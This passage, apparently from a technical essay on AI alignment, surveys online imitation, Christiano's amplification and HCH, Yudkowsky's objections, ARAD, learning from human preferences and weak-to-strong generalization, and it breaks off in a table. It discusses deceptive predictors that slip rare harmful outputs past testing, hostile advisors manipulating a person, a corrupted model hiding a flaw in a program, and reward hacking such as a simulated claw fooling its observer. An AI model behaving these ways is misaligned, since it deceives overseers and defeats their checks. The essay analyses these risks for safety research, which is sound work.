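Cohen and colleagues tried the method on a small simulated problem, in which a travel agency employee recommends restaurants to three clients. For each recommendation, she answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She says yes to each with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. Three clients and four questions make twelve probabilities, so the imitator has 3¹², or 531,441, candidate combinations to consider. A client leaves if the recommendations fit some other pattern of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore leaves after one recommendation without one.

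At step 1,000 of one run, the candidate with the most weight gave a certain combination of answers for the second client a probability of 22%. Other candidates in the set gave it between 11% and 44%, so the imitator chose that combination on its own with the lowest of these probabilities, 11%.

Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the employee an average of about 487 questions per run, and no client ever left. The employee therefore made around 4% of the roughly 12,300 recommendations that clients needed in each run. As a share of all steps, the questions came to only 1.5%, because on most steps no client wants anything. The result shows that the method can work with far fewer questions than the theorem allows. It does not test the method's main assumption, because the researchers built the list of candidates to include the employee's true policy.

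### Why the guarantee also limits success

Theorem 5 applies to every event, good or bad. Its proof doesn't refer to harm, which is a strength because nobody has to define a disaster in advance. But the theorem restricts unprecedented successes as much as unprecedented disasters. For example, "the company's database is destroyed" and "the company has a database design that no engineer there could have invented" are both very unlikely when the engineer does the work. If the engineer could never produce the design, the imitator will never produce it either, as long as the true model stays in the set.

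Online imitation of this kind makes a copy more faithful, which can bring a poor copy up to the demonstrator's skill level, but not beyond it. It prevents errors from growing and lets the copy ask the demonstrator about situations outside the record. The copy also keeps its advantages of speed and numbers. But it loses the improvement that comes from sharpening, since a faithful imitator plays an unusually good game of chess about as rarely as the players it copied.

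In theory, the candidates can include policies that change with experience, since each can depend on everything that has happened so far. An imitator with the right candidate could therefore keep learning as its demonstrator does, something Byrnes doubts a trained network can do. But somebody would first have to include the demonstrator's way of learning among the candidates, and the imitator would still only match the demonstrator.

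### How loose the bound is

The travel agency has 17 possible actions, and Cohen and colleagues set α to 10⁻¹⁴. If all candidates start with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Theorem 1's upper limit on the number of questions is then vastly larger than the number of steps, though the imitator needed only 487 questions. Theorem 2 is much more useful here because it limits the chance of losing the true model to at most about five in a billion.

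Theorem 5 works well for events that the demonstrator would never cause. Their probability p is exactly zero, so P is also zero. This covers the missing star. For anything merely unlikely, the bound is almost useless. Over 32,768 steps, it falls below 100% only if p is less than about 10 to the power of −27 billion billion, and no disaster involving a real person is that improbable. The bound is loose partly because the proof allows an action's probability to double on a step where the imitator is certain to ask, even though the imitator does exactly what the demonstrator does on that step.

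The number of questions depends heavily on w, the weight of the true model. Since α must be smaller than w, the bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w, so halving w makes the bound about sixteen times as large. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and do not know whether a better bound is possible.

Christiano raised the issue in the comments on Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He imagined N equally plausible candidates, with each wrong one proposing a catastrophe at a different moment. The imitator would have to ask a question at each of those moments, or about N questions in total. For a realistic model of a person, he thought N might exceed 2 to the power of 100 trillion. Cohen agreed that no better bound was possible in the worst case, but found that case implausible because most wrong candidates would fail to predict even a first paragraph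 of text. If every answer eliminates half of the candidates, twenty answers reduce a million to one. The wrong candidates that remain predict well until the moment they propose a catastrophe, and the number of questions then depends on how much weight they have compared with the true model.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a method that uses this comparison. Suppose the demonstrator has two options and always acts the same way in the same situation. Suppose also that the dangerous candidates have a total weight of at most ε and the true model has a weight of at least δ. The system acts without querying the demonstrator if the candidates supporting one option outweigh the others by more than ε, because the dangerous candidates cannot then have decided the choice, or if no candidate supports the other option. It needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ queries. If ε is one in a thousand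 and δ is one in a million, that is about a thousand queries instead of a million.

Christiano accepted that this settles the question for such demonstrators, but he thought it quite possible that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He also doubted that waiting for an answer is always safe, since many cautious systems might stop and ask at the same time.

### When the true demonstrator is not on the list

The theorems assume that one of the candidate models is exactly right. Cohen and colleagues say that this is often unrealistic, because a computer model of a person will always differ from the person. If the true model is missing, the weight shifts to whichever candidates come closest. Once these agree with each other, the imitator stops querying the engineer, even if they are all wrong. For example, if the engineer always phones a colleague before an irreversible change but every candidate leaves this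 out, the imitator would make such changes without the call and without querying the engineer.

Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that the imitator would still avoid a disaster that the best available candidate rarely causes. Later results on ordinary imitation give some reason for doubt. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied the case where no candidate matches the demonstrator exactly. They compared the model that training selects with the best one available, measuring each model's distance from the demonstrator over whole sequences of actions. With next-token prediction, the selected model's squared distance can be larger than the best candidate's by a factor that grows with the length of the sequence. Over a thousand steps, if the best candidate's squared distance is 0.0001, the selected model's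 can be something like 0.1.

In principle, the data contain enough information to avoid this growth, but the method that does so is impractical. No training objective that adds up errors step by step can avoid this growth, including those used in online imitation. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that, for one simple class of models, no efficient algorithm can do much better, given a standard assumption from cryptography.

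Other papers replace the assumption about the demonstrator. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) assumes that the true measure of success belongs to a known class, and looks for a policy that does well by every measure in that class. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) makes assumptions about the environment, and proves that the copy can come arbitrarily close to the expert's performance. Neither result replaces Theorem 5, because both concern average performance, which a one-in-a-billion catastrophe barely changes if its harm is bounded. Kosoy hopes to extend the guarantee itself using infra-Bayesianism, a theory that allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world, but Christiano was fairly unsure that this would work.

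### Approximations that can run

The travel-agency imitator could handle half a million candidates because its twelve unknown probabilities can be updated separately. No similar shortcut is available for imitating a person at a keyboard. Cohen and colleagues note that the candidates could be all programs that run in time proportional to the length of their input, which would make the imitator computable but too slow to be practical.

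A practical substitute is to train several networks and ask for help when they disagree. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, did this with ten networks learning to balance a pendulum. The system acts only if the networks' answers are close to each other and their average is close to the expert's action. In a simulated running robot, checking only for disagreement produced a better imitator at the same level of safety than checking only the distance from the expert. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) instead trains the system to recognise when to ask. In a driving simulator, the system asked mainly when its action differed most from the expert's, so it needed fewer demonstrations.

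Neither method has a guarantee like Theorem 5. Ten networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, and none of them has to be close to the true demonstrator.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, keep the idea of using the lowest probabilities but drop the need for a true model. Their method starts with k existing AI models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which (this s is unrelated to the one above). It picks a model at random and has it produce an answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to

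(average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it) / (average of all k probabilities).

If the answer fails, the method tries again, up to R times, and then declines to answer. The risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. With R at 10 and an average risk of one in a million, the risk is at most one in 100,000.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If all three give an answer the same probability, the method always accepts it. If only one of them would write it, the two lowest probabilities are zero and the method always rejects it. This blocks a flaw that one corrupted model hides in a program, even if no inspector could find it. But it also blocks a brilliant solution that only one model could find. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because the model that finds such a solution might also be the malicious one. Theorem 5 has the same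 tradeoff between preventing unusual harm and allowing unusual success.

A more immediate problem is that even harmless language models often give very different probabilities to the same long text, so the method would decline to answer most of the time. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the approach by identifying models that are unsafe for a particular task and excluding them from the decision. Both methods assess one answer at a time, so unlike Theorem 5, they do not cover harm that builds up over many interactions.

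*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) extends the idea of asking when in doubt to agents that seek reward, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends it to settings where mistakes are permanent. A developer could also require a reward-trained agent to stay close to the policy of a cautious imitator.

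## Copying a person who has AI assistants

A faithful imitator cannot outperform the person it copies, so a developer who wants a more capable AI without training it on reward can try to improve that person's performance. Christiano proposed giving the person AI assistants that are copies of that person, a process he called bootstrapping. *Amplification* is the step in which the assistants help the person do what the person could not do alone.

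### How the process works

With the engineer as the demonstrator, the developer would proceed as follows:

1. Train a copy on the engineer's unaided work.
2. Give the engineer several of these copies as assistants, and a job too large for one person in the time available. The engineer divides the job into questions, passes them to the copies, reads the answers and decides what to do.
3. Record the result, and train a new copy to produce it directly, without assistants. Researchers call this step *distillation*.
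4. Replace the assistants with the new copy and repeat from step 2.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines *imitative amplification* as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), where Amp(M) is a person who answers a question with access to M.

Suppose the engineer has an hour to review a database design and asks one copy how much traffic the design can handle, another what happens when a server fails, and a third which existing programs would break. If each copy does an hour of work, the review contains four hours of work, and the new copy learns to produce such a review by itself. In the next round each assistant does four hours of work, so the total is 1 + 3 × 4 = 13 hours. After five rounds it is 364 hours, or about nine working weeks. These totals are the best case, since they assume that nothing is lost when the work is divided and copied.

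The target is always what a person decided to do, and nobody scores the results. The imitation ceiling holds in every round, because the new copy does no better than the engineer with assistants, but that team becomes a stronger demonstrator each time. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out that the teamwork need not be efficient. If ten copies do only 10% better than one, the next copy still has something to learn. The copies can also work one after another, without the internal politics of a human team.

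### A tree of people consulting copies of people

If the copying were perfect and the developer could repeat the process forever, the result would be a person who consults copies of themselves, who consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano named this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and proposed it as a precise definition of what a person would conclude after enough thought. Nobody can build the whole tree of copies, because each round of training adds only one level.

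In the weaker version of HCH, copies only pass questions down and answers up. In the stronger version, they can also message each other and share a memory, which in principle lets them carry out any computer program by hand. The tree's shape then no longer limits what they can compute, but they may be running a program that none of them understands.

A real system's abilities would also depend on how good its learning method is. Christiano noted in 2016 that a version of HCH built from a predictor cannot be more capable than the predictor. He guessed that a version trained to give answers the assisted person rates highly could probably match the abilities of its learning method, but that a version that only predicts the person probably could not. Bootstrapping might therefore make an imitator much more capable than the original person but still less capable than a reward-trained agent built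 with the same technology.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested the process on five puzzles, using a short program in place of the person. The program could divide a question into parts and look up simple facts, but it relied on the copy for the rest.

| Puzzle | Question | How the program divided it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated reshuffling | Where is an item after k reshuffles? | Do half of the reshuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
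| Chain of definitions | What is the value of this variable? | Find the two variables that define it, then combine them | 6,000 |
| Connected groups | Which label does this point's group have? | Find a point nearer to the label and ask again from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network? | Find the first step and ask again from there | 24,000 |
| Pattern search | What is the sum of all entries that match a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

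In the first puzzle, a fixed rule reshuffles up to 64 items. The copy began by answering at random, so the program had to rely on its own lookups and could only work out the result of two or three reshuffles. Once the copy had learned those answers, the program could combine them to work out 4 to 7 reshuffles, then 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63. By the end, the copy could answer the longest questions directly, although nobody had supplied the correct answers.

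The copy learned almost as fast as a network trained on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed at most 24,000 calls to the program, because a second network learned to imitate how the program divided questions and then divided most of them itself. If the program had been a person, this would have saved them a great deal of work.

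The results show that training can be stable even though each copy learns from a target that keeps changing. But a programmer had written the method for dividing problems in advance, so the results do not show that people can divide real problems, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. Christiano and Amodei called the research preliminary in OpenAI's account of it. In the 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues also expected many important uses to go beyond imitation, by learning a reward from the assisted person's behaviour and training the AI to maximise it. This would remove much of the reason for copying a person.

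### How errors add up

Suppose each question leads to three subquestions, down to a depth of five. The tree then has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 nodes, and one copy handles each node. If each copy makes an error 1% of the time and nobody catches the errors, the whole answer is right with probability 0.99³⁶⁴, or about 2.6%. Distillation does not avoid this, even though the developer never runs the whole tree, because each new copy learns from answers that already contain its assistants' errors.

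Repeating the work helps a lot if the errors are independent. If three copies attempt each node and the majority wins, a node fails only when at least two are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The whole answer is then right about 90% of the time.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a stricter vote, in which copies keep answering until one answer leads by k votes. If each attempt is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the chosen answer is right with probability

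1 / (1 + [(1 − p)/p]^k).

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the tree of 364 nodes would be right more than 99.9% of the time and would need about 3.1 attempts per node on average.

Meyerson and colleagues applied this method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They assigned each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and required a lead of three votes to accept a move. The system made every move correctly.

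This is strong evidence that voting can keep a very long chain of work free of errors, but it tests only part of Christiano's process. The researchers chose how to divide the puzzle and put the overall strategy in every prompt. No person helped solve it, and nobody trained a new model on the result. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish between carrying out a plan and having the insight to create one, and their experiment tests only the first. In a preliminary follow-up, the models also divided the task themselves, with promising results on multiplying large numbers.

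### Why independence is the weak assumption

Copies of one engineer share the engineer's misconceptions. If the engineer misunderstands how a database handles lost connections, three copies will probably misunderstand it in the same way, so a majority vote won't correct the error. In the tree of 364 nodes, if all three copies share one error in ten, the overall chance of success falls from 90% to about 64%. If they share half of the errors, it falls to about 16%.

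Language models share many of their errors. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation ρ between the errors of two copies was about 0.70. They estimated the number of independent forecasters that N copies are worth as

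N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For ten copies, this gives about 1.4. Going from 5 copies to 40 did not improve accuracy, and the market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy alone. The questions were about popular misconceptions, which may have made the correlation higher than it would be on other topics.

Training beyond imitation seems to make the copies more correlated. In one eight-billion-parameter model, training towards preferred answers raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The correlation for a base model was only 0.36, probably partly because the model was guessing, as it was right only 59% of the time on two-option questions. Sampling at a lower temperature also increased the correlation. A developer who uses these methods to remove the copies' random errors therefore gains less from having them vote.

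Using different models helps only somewhat. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors matched. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors.

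Meyerson and colleagues also had this problem. On some moves the first two votes were both wrong far more often than independent errors would explain, and one move took 18 rounds to decide. They reduced the problem by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, since both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Their method worked for a puzzle with one correct move at each step. But many questions have many acceptable answers, as Christiano pointed out in 2016, so good copies may never agree. He suggested that three copies each propose an answer and then vote on which proposals to approve. This requires good copies to recognise good answers, and it fails if a bad copy is much more capable than the others.

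### What happens over several rounds

Some recent experiments have repeated the training step on language models, again without a person. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, improved from 21% to 66% on competition mathematics in 30 training steps. By step 50 its score had fallen to 65%. Its answers had also grown from about 3,500 tokens to 20,000, so much of the improvement may come from longer reasoning.

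*ReSAIL* (2026) studies a method closer to amplification. A model gets extra information during training and learns to act the same way without it. The extra information plays a role like that of the assistants. The paper found that repeating this cycle does not guarantee continued improvement, and it proposes changes to which steps the model learns from. Both results concern models that learn from themselves, whereas a person coordinating the work might notice when it stops improving. But they are a reason to doubt that each round will build on the last indefinitely.

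### Whether people can do the parts

Christiano and colleagues expected that people could divide many large tasks. In their example, a person choosing between two designs for a public transport system could have one assistant estimate construction costs and another forecast how many people would use each route, then decide how to weigh the answers. For work with a well-known process, such as the stages of software development, people can write the plan in advance. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) notes that such plans save the model from planning but cannot adapt to an unusual case.

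Yudkowsky doubted that this would work for new ideas. *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, records his objections and Christiano's replies from 2018. He imagined assistants that each exist for one day, know arithmetic at the start and can understand algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced, calculus-based method of training neural networks. No single assistant would live long enough to understand the problem. The group might succeed by carrying out a program that does understand it, but each assistant would then be following steps it didn't understand, like a dog trained to operate a computer.

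Christiano replied that the disagreement was about how far people can divide mental work, and that experiments on simple tasks should settle it. He believed that even people with little time would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter. He also accepted that amplification works no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. If copies cannot learn new concepts, as Byrnes argues, it may work much worse.

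The same example raises a safety problem, because an assistant's good intentions only affect things the assistant understands. Thousands of kind people could pass notes for a program without seeing its purpose, and their kindness would not change what it does. Christiano agreed that a system of trustworthy parts need not be trustworthy, but argued that danger comes from particular kinds of optimisation, meaning a search for whatever scores highest by some measure. He hoped to start with assistants that do not search in dangerous ways and to combine them without adding such a search.

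This is harder than it sounds because searching is a natural way for a team to work. An engineer might ask a thousand assistants for a design each and have others pick the most convincing one. Choosing this way favors convincing designs, whether or not they are sound, even if no one wants to deceive the engineer. Christiano accepted that if the copies end up carrying out a dangerous search, the method has failed.

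### When the copies are not exact

Yudkowsky considered exact imitation the most interesting part of the plan. An exact copy of a good person would have no hidden purposes that the person lacks. Ordinary training gives no such assurance. A developer can check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but would find it much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending phone signals.

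He worried that this advantage disappears quickly when the copy is inexact. A copy slightly less intelligent than the person but otherwise identical would probably be safe, but one that merely seems human to other humans could have any flaw that people cannot detect. In later rounds, developers would make inexact copies of groups of inexact copies, and he saw no reason to assume that goodness would survive this.

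If predicting a person can be harder than being one, as he argues, an AI that could imitate a person exactly might already be dangerous. Developers would need some other reason to trust it before they could begin the first round.

Testing the copy against the person may not reveal rare flaws. Suppose a deceptive predictor matches the person perfectly, except that it assigns a one-in-a-million chance to a harmful message. After a million comparisons with what the person writes, the odds in its favour fall by a factor of only about 2.7. Reducing them by a factor of 1,000 would take about seven million comparisons. In Yudkowsky's example, each comparison takes a day of someone's time, so seven million would take about 19,000 years of human work. Christiano guessed that a cleverer method would need only a small, fixed number of comparisons for each bad predictor, but he did not have such a method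 ready.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was not plausible, but said that his plan did not depend on it. He wanted a stronger overseer to examine the internal workings of each weaker copy, and he wanted methods for finding the situations in which a copy would behave worst. He wrote that if either turned out to be impossible, he would be largely convinced that the plan was doomed. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* includes a similar check, in which the person and the current model together inspect the model whenever it changes. After this reply, the case for safety depends on people understanding what goes on inside the copies as well as on imitation.

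### When the person adds only cost

In some domains, bootstrapping turns into ordinary reinforcement learning. For example, a chess player could ask the assistants how good the position would be after each possible move. The player then only has to find the highest estimate, play that move, and record the estimate as the value of the current position. The next assistants learn from these records. This is almost exactly Q-learning, the algorithm that the deep Q network used to learn Atari games.

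Christiano granted this and found it somewhat reassuring, because it means bootstrapping can imitate a method known to work. But a person who follows a fixed rule makes training take far more resources and contributes no judgement, so their involvement gives no reason to trust the result. He concluded that a convincing demonstration would need a task in which the person adds enough to justify the extra resources.

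Yudkowsky also argued that AlphaGo, the DeepMind Go program Christiano had used as a model for amplification, could keep improving because the rules of Go determine who won. A program trained only on its own opinions after longer thought would have no such check, and would stop improving once longer thought no longer changed those opinions. Bootstrapping may therefore be easiest on tasks where a score is available, which are also tasks that don't need the person.

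### Wyeth's proposal

In 2025 Cole Wyeth, working with Abram Demski, proposed *adversarially robust augmentation and distillation* (ARAD). Wyeth considered HCH and related schemes unstable and wanted a safer way to make the person more capable. Like Christiano's plan, ARAD trains a new AI on what an assisted person does. Christiano's assistants are copies of the person, which achieve more by working together. ARAD instead uses an *advisor*, an AI that is slightly more intelligent than the person and may be hostile.

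The plan supplements the person's judgement with a protocol, a set of rules for which advice to request and when to rely on it. Developers record what the person and the advisor do together, then train a single imitator to reproduce it. The imitator takes the person's place and receives a slightly more intelligent advisor, and the process repeats.

Wyeth illustrates the protocol with a bet. A person can take $6 or accept a gamble in which one of ten numbers is drawn at random. Each number is a scrambled message that is very hard to unscramble, and the gamble pays $10 if a certain digit of the drawn number's original message is 1. The advisor can unscramble some of the numbers and prove the result.

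If the advisor proves that seven of the ten numbers pay, the gamble is worth at least $7, and the person should accept. If it proves this for only five, the person should decline, since the advisor may be hiding that the other five lose, which would make the gamble worth only $5. But if the person knows that the other five are too hard even for the advisor, its silence about them isn't evidence that they lose. Each then has an even chance of paying, so the gamble is worth $7.50. The person can therefore benefit from the advice without trusting the advisor, as long as the person knows how much the advisor can compute.

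Only the distillation step depends on imitation being safe, and for that Wyeth relies on Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is probably existentially safe. Most of the plan could work without distillation, but the result would be slower or less capable. The safety of the advice depends on the protocol, and most of the mathematics for that does not exist yet. Wyeth estimated about a 25% chance of catastrophic failure even if everyone did everything right.

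Byrnes objected that the successive advisors might share a goal and work together to manipulate the person. Wyeth thought this unlikely, because each advisor would come from a separate training run. Wyeth later came to doubt the plan because a language model can do a vast amount of calculation during training and store the results. Nobody can therefore be sure what the model is unable to compute, and the person in the last version of the bet needs to know this.

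### What remains of the safety argument

An exact copy of a person with AI assistants does no worse than that person would have done with them. If nobody adds a reward, training also gives the copy no incentive to seek high scores by unintended means. These two parts of the original argument hold through every round of bootstrapping, to the extent that the copying is accurate.

The claim that the demonstrator is safe is much weaker when the demonstrator has AI assistants. Cohen and Hutter argue from how humans have behaved so far, but no human has ever had thousands of AI copies working for them around the clock. An engineer might approve a dangerous plan because an assistant's summary left out an important fact. The next copy would learn to produce such plans directly, and comparing its behavior with the assisted engineer's would not reveal the problem.

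Online imitation would not solve this problem. Its guarantee compares the copy with the demonstrator, so it would allow the copy any invention that the assistants make possible and any disaster that they make more likely. A developer would need separate evidence that the engineer and the assistants are safe together, and new evidence each time the assistants change.

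## Learning from human judgement and reward

With or without assistants, the engineer has to produce good work before a copy can learn to produce it. But people can often recognise work they could not have done themselves. An engineer who has failed for a week to speed up a program can tell within minutes that a colleague's version runs faster and still gives the right results. An AI trained on such judgements is limited by what people can judge rather than by what they can do. Where a computer can check the result, as with a game of chess or a formal proof, the AI can learn without a human judge. Either way it becomes a reward-trained agent, and nothing in this training requires it to act as a person would unless the developer adds a penalty for departing from human behaviour.

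### Training on comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human judgements. Their method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it towards higher predicted reward.
2. A person watches pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and says which clip is better.
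3. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices, and its predictions supply the reward for the first process.

The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number and adds the numbers up. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

A clip whose total is higher by 1 should win 73% of the time, and one whose total is higher by 2 should win 88%. The difference between two chess players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other in much the same way. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people sometimes answer carelessly even when the comparison is easy.

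The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. People cannot easily demonstrate a movement with a body so unlike their own, and it is unclear how to write a formula that rewards a good flip. The researchers compared 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. An imitator could not have learned either movement, because there were no demonstrations to copy.

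Other experiments used tasks with a known score, which the researchers hid from the agent. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the score. The results on Atari games were mixed. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human judgement did better than a standard algorithm trained on the score, because people preferred any progress towards overtaking a car, while the score only counted cars overtaken.

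People have to keep judging the agent's behavior during training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons for the game Pong at the beginning, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical rallies. The reward model had learned from the clumsy play of an untrained agent, and it made poor predictions when the agent played better.

### The limits of judging

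A judge's mistakes matter more as the task gets harder. Suppose an AI finds the right repair for a software fault in 10% of its attempts, and an engineer accepts every right repair but also 5% of the wrong ones. About 69% of the accepted repairs are right. On a much harder fault, where only 0.1% of attempts are right, the same engineer accepts about 50 wrong repairs for every right one. Training that reinforces accepted repairs would then mostly teach the AI to write wrong repairs that look right to the engineer.

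This can happen without anything like an intention to deceive. Rogero's survey for MIRI, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), describes an early case in which a simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball but learned to hover in front of it, which looked like a successful grab to the human observer.

The obvious remedy is to have AI assistants help the judge, as they help the demonstrator in amplification. One assistant can criticise a proposed repair, and others can each check a small part of it. This works to the extent that faults are easier to find than to avoid and the assistants do not share the blind spots of the AI they are checking. It raises the limit on judgement but does not remove it. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, top players at first took its 37th move in the second game for a blunder. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use this "Move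 37" to illustrate that reinforcement learning can find strategies the world's best experts do not understand at the time. They doubt that better judging methods will expand human understanding enough to cover every such strategy.

### Strong models with weak supervisors

A strong model might also learn more from a weak judge than the judge knows. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they trained the same strong model on correct labels. They then calculated how much of the gap between the two models the weak labels had closed:

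share of the gap recovered = (result with weak labels − score of the weak model) / (result with correct labels − score of the weak model).

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels but 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, the strong model has recovered half of the gap. Half was the typical share when a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on 22 language tasks. The strong model did better than its supervisor, whose mistakes it could have copied, because it had already learned a lot about the tasks in its earlier training. The labels mainly showed it which of its abilities to use.

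The researchers then changed the training to favour confident predictions, so that the strong model would keep its own answer when it disagreed with a label. This raised the share to nearly 80% on language tasks. But none of their methods worked in every setting, and the results were particularly poor when the model had to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people prefer. Developers need this ability to train an AI on human judgement, so Burns and colleagues concluded that the usual methods will probably work badly for superhuman models without improvement.

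They also named two ways in which their experiment may be easier than the real problem. First, the strong model had read a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, so the labels only had to bring out human-level ability that it had already learned by imitation. It would have no such examples of superhuman ability. Second, a future model will know human behaviour very well, which may make it easier to learn to say what the human judge would say than to say what is true, and the judge's level would then become the limit again.

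*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds on the strong model's errors and attributes the main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor has to be fairly accurate, with confidence that matches how often it is right, and too much training on its labels teaches the strong model the supervisor's mistakes. For tasks where the answer is a number, the paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount the two disagree. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10 on the same scale, the strong model's error is at most 0.20.

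All of the improvement thus comes from cases where the strong model disagrees with its supervisor. In the experiments, the researchers had the correct answers, so they could see that most of these disagreements were improvements. A person supervising a superhuman model will not have those answers and may be unable to tell an improvement from a mistake or a deception.

### Rewards that need no human judge

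*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes a program that learns from a mediocre expert and surpasses it on tasks with a reliable score. The program follows the expert while the expert's choices look better than its own, then relies on its own experience once they do not. The demonstrations made learning faster, and the score gave the program a reason to depart from them. The program earned up to 130% more reward than a standard program that learned from the score alone, and it outperformed earlier imitation methods that could not exceed the expert.

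The clearest comparison between imitation and reward comes from Go. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself, with the result of each game as the reward. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professional players' moves, but the self-taught one beat it at Go within 24 hours of training. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

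Playing Go better thus no longer meant playing more like a human. The same was true of the earlier AlphaGo, which DeepMind first trained to imitate human games and then improved through self-play. DeepMind put the probability that a human would play AlphaGo's Move 37 at about one in 10,000. By the measure of evidence that underlies KL divergence, that move alone provides about 13 bits of evidence that the player was not human. Such departures from human play are harmless in Go, because the rules define winning exactly and a strange move can at worst lose the game.

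David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI in general should follow this path. They said that developers had already used most of the best human data, or soon would, and that such data cannot contain discoveries people have yet to make. They proposed that agents instead learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurable consequences, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam results, rather than on a person's opinion of an action before its consequences are known. If a person judges actions in advance, the agent will never learn a strategy that the person underrates.

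Silver and Sutton accepted that such agents would give people fewer opportunities to step in. But they argued that people could adjust the reward when dissatisfied, and that the time needed for experiments in the physical world might slow progress. Adjusting the reward depends on people noticing that something is wrong.

### Does reward add ability or bring it out?

A language model already has many abilities before reward training, so an improvement afterwards might come from those abilities rather than new ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

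Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. Its average success rate is 6% with one attempt per problem, but with 256 attempts at each it almost certainly solves both. After reward training, it solves A in 60% of attempts and B in none. Its average success rate with one attempt rises to 30%, but it can now solve only one of the two problems, however many attempts it gets.

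Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The table gives the percentage of 821 competition problems that the base model Qwen2.5-7B solved at different points in its reward training. None of these problems appeared in that training.

| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
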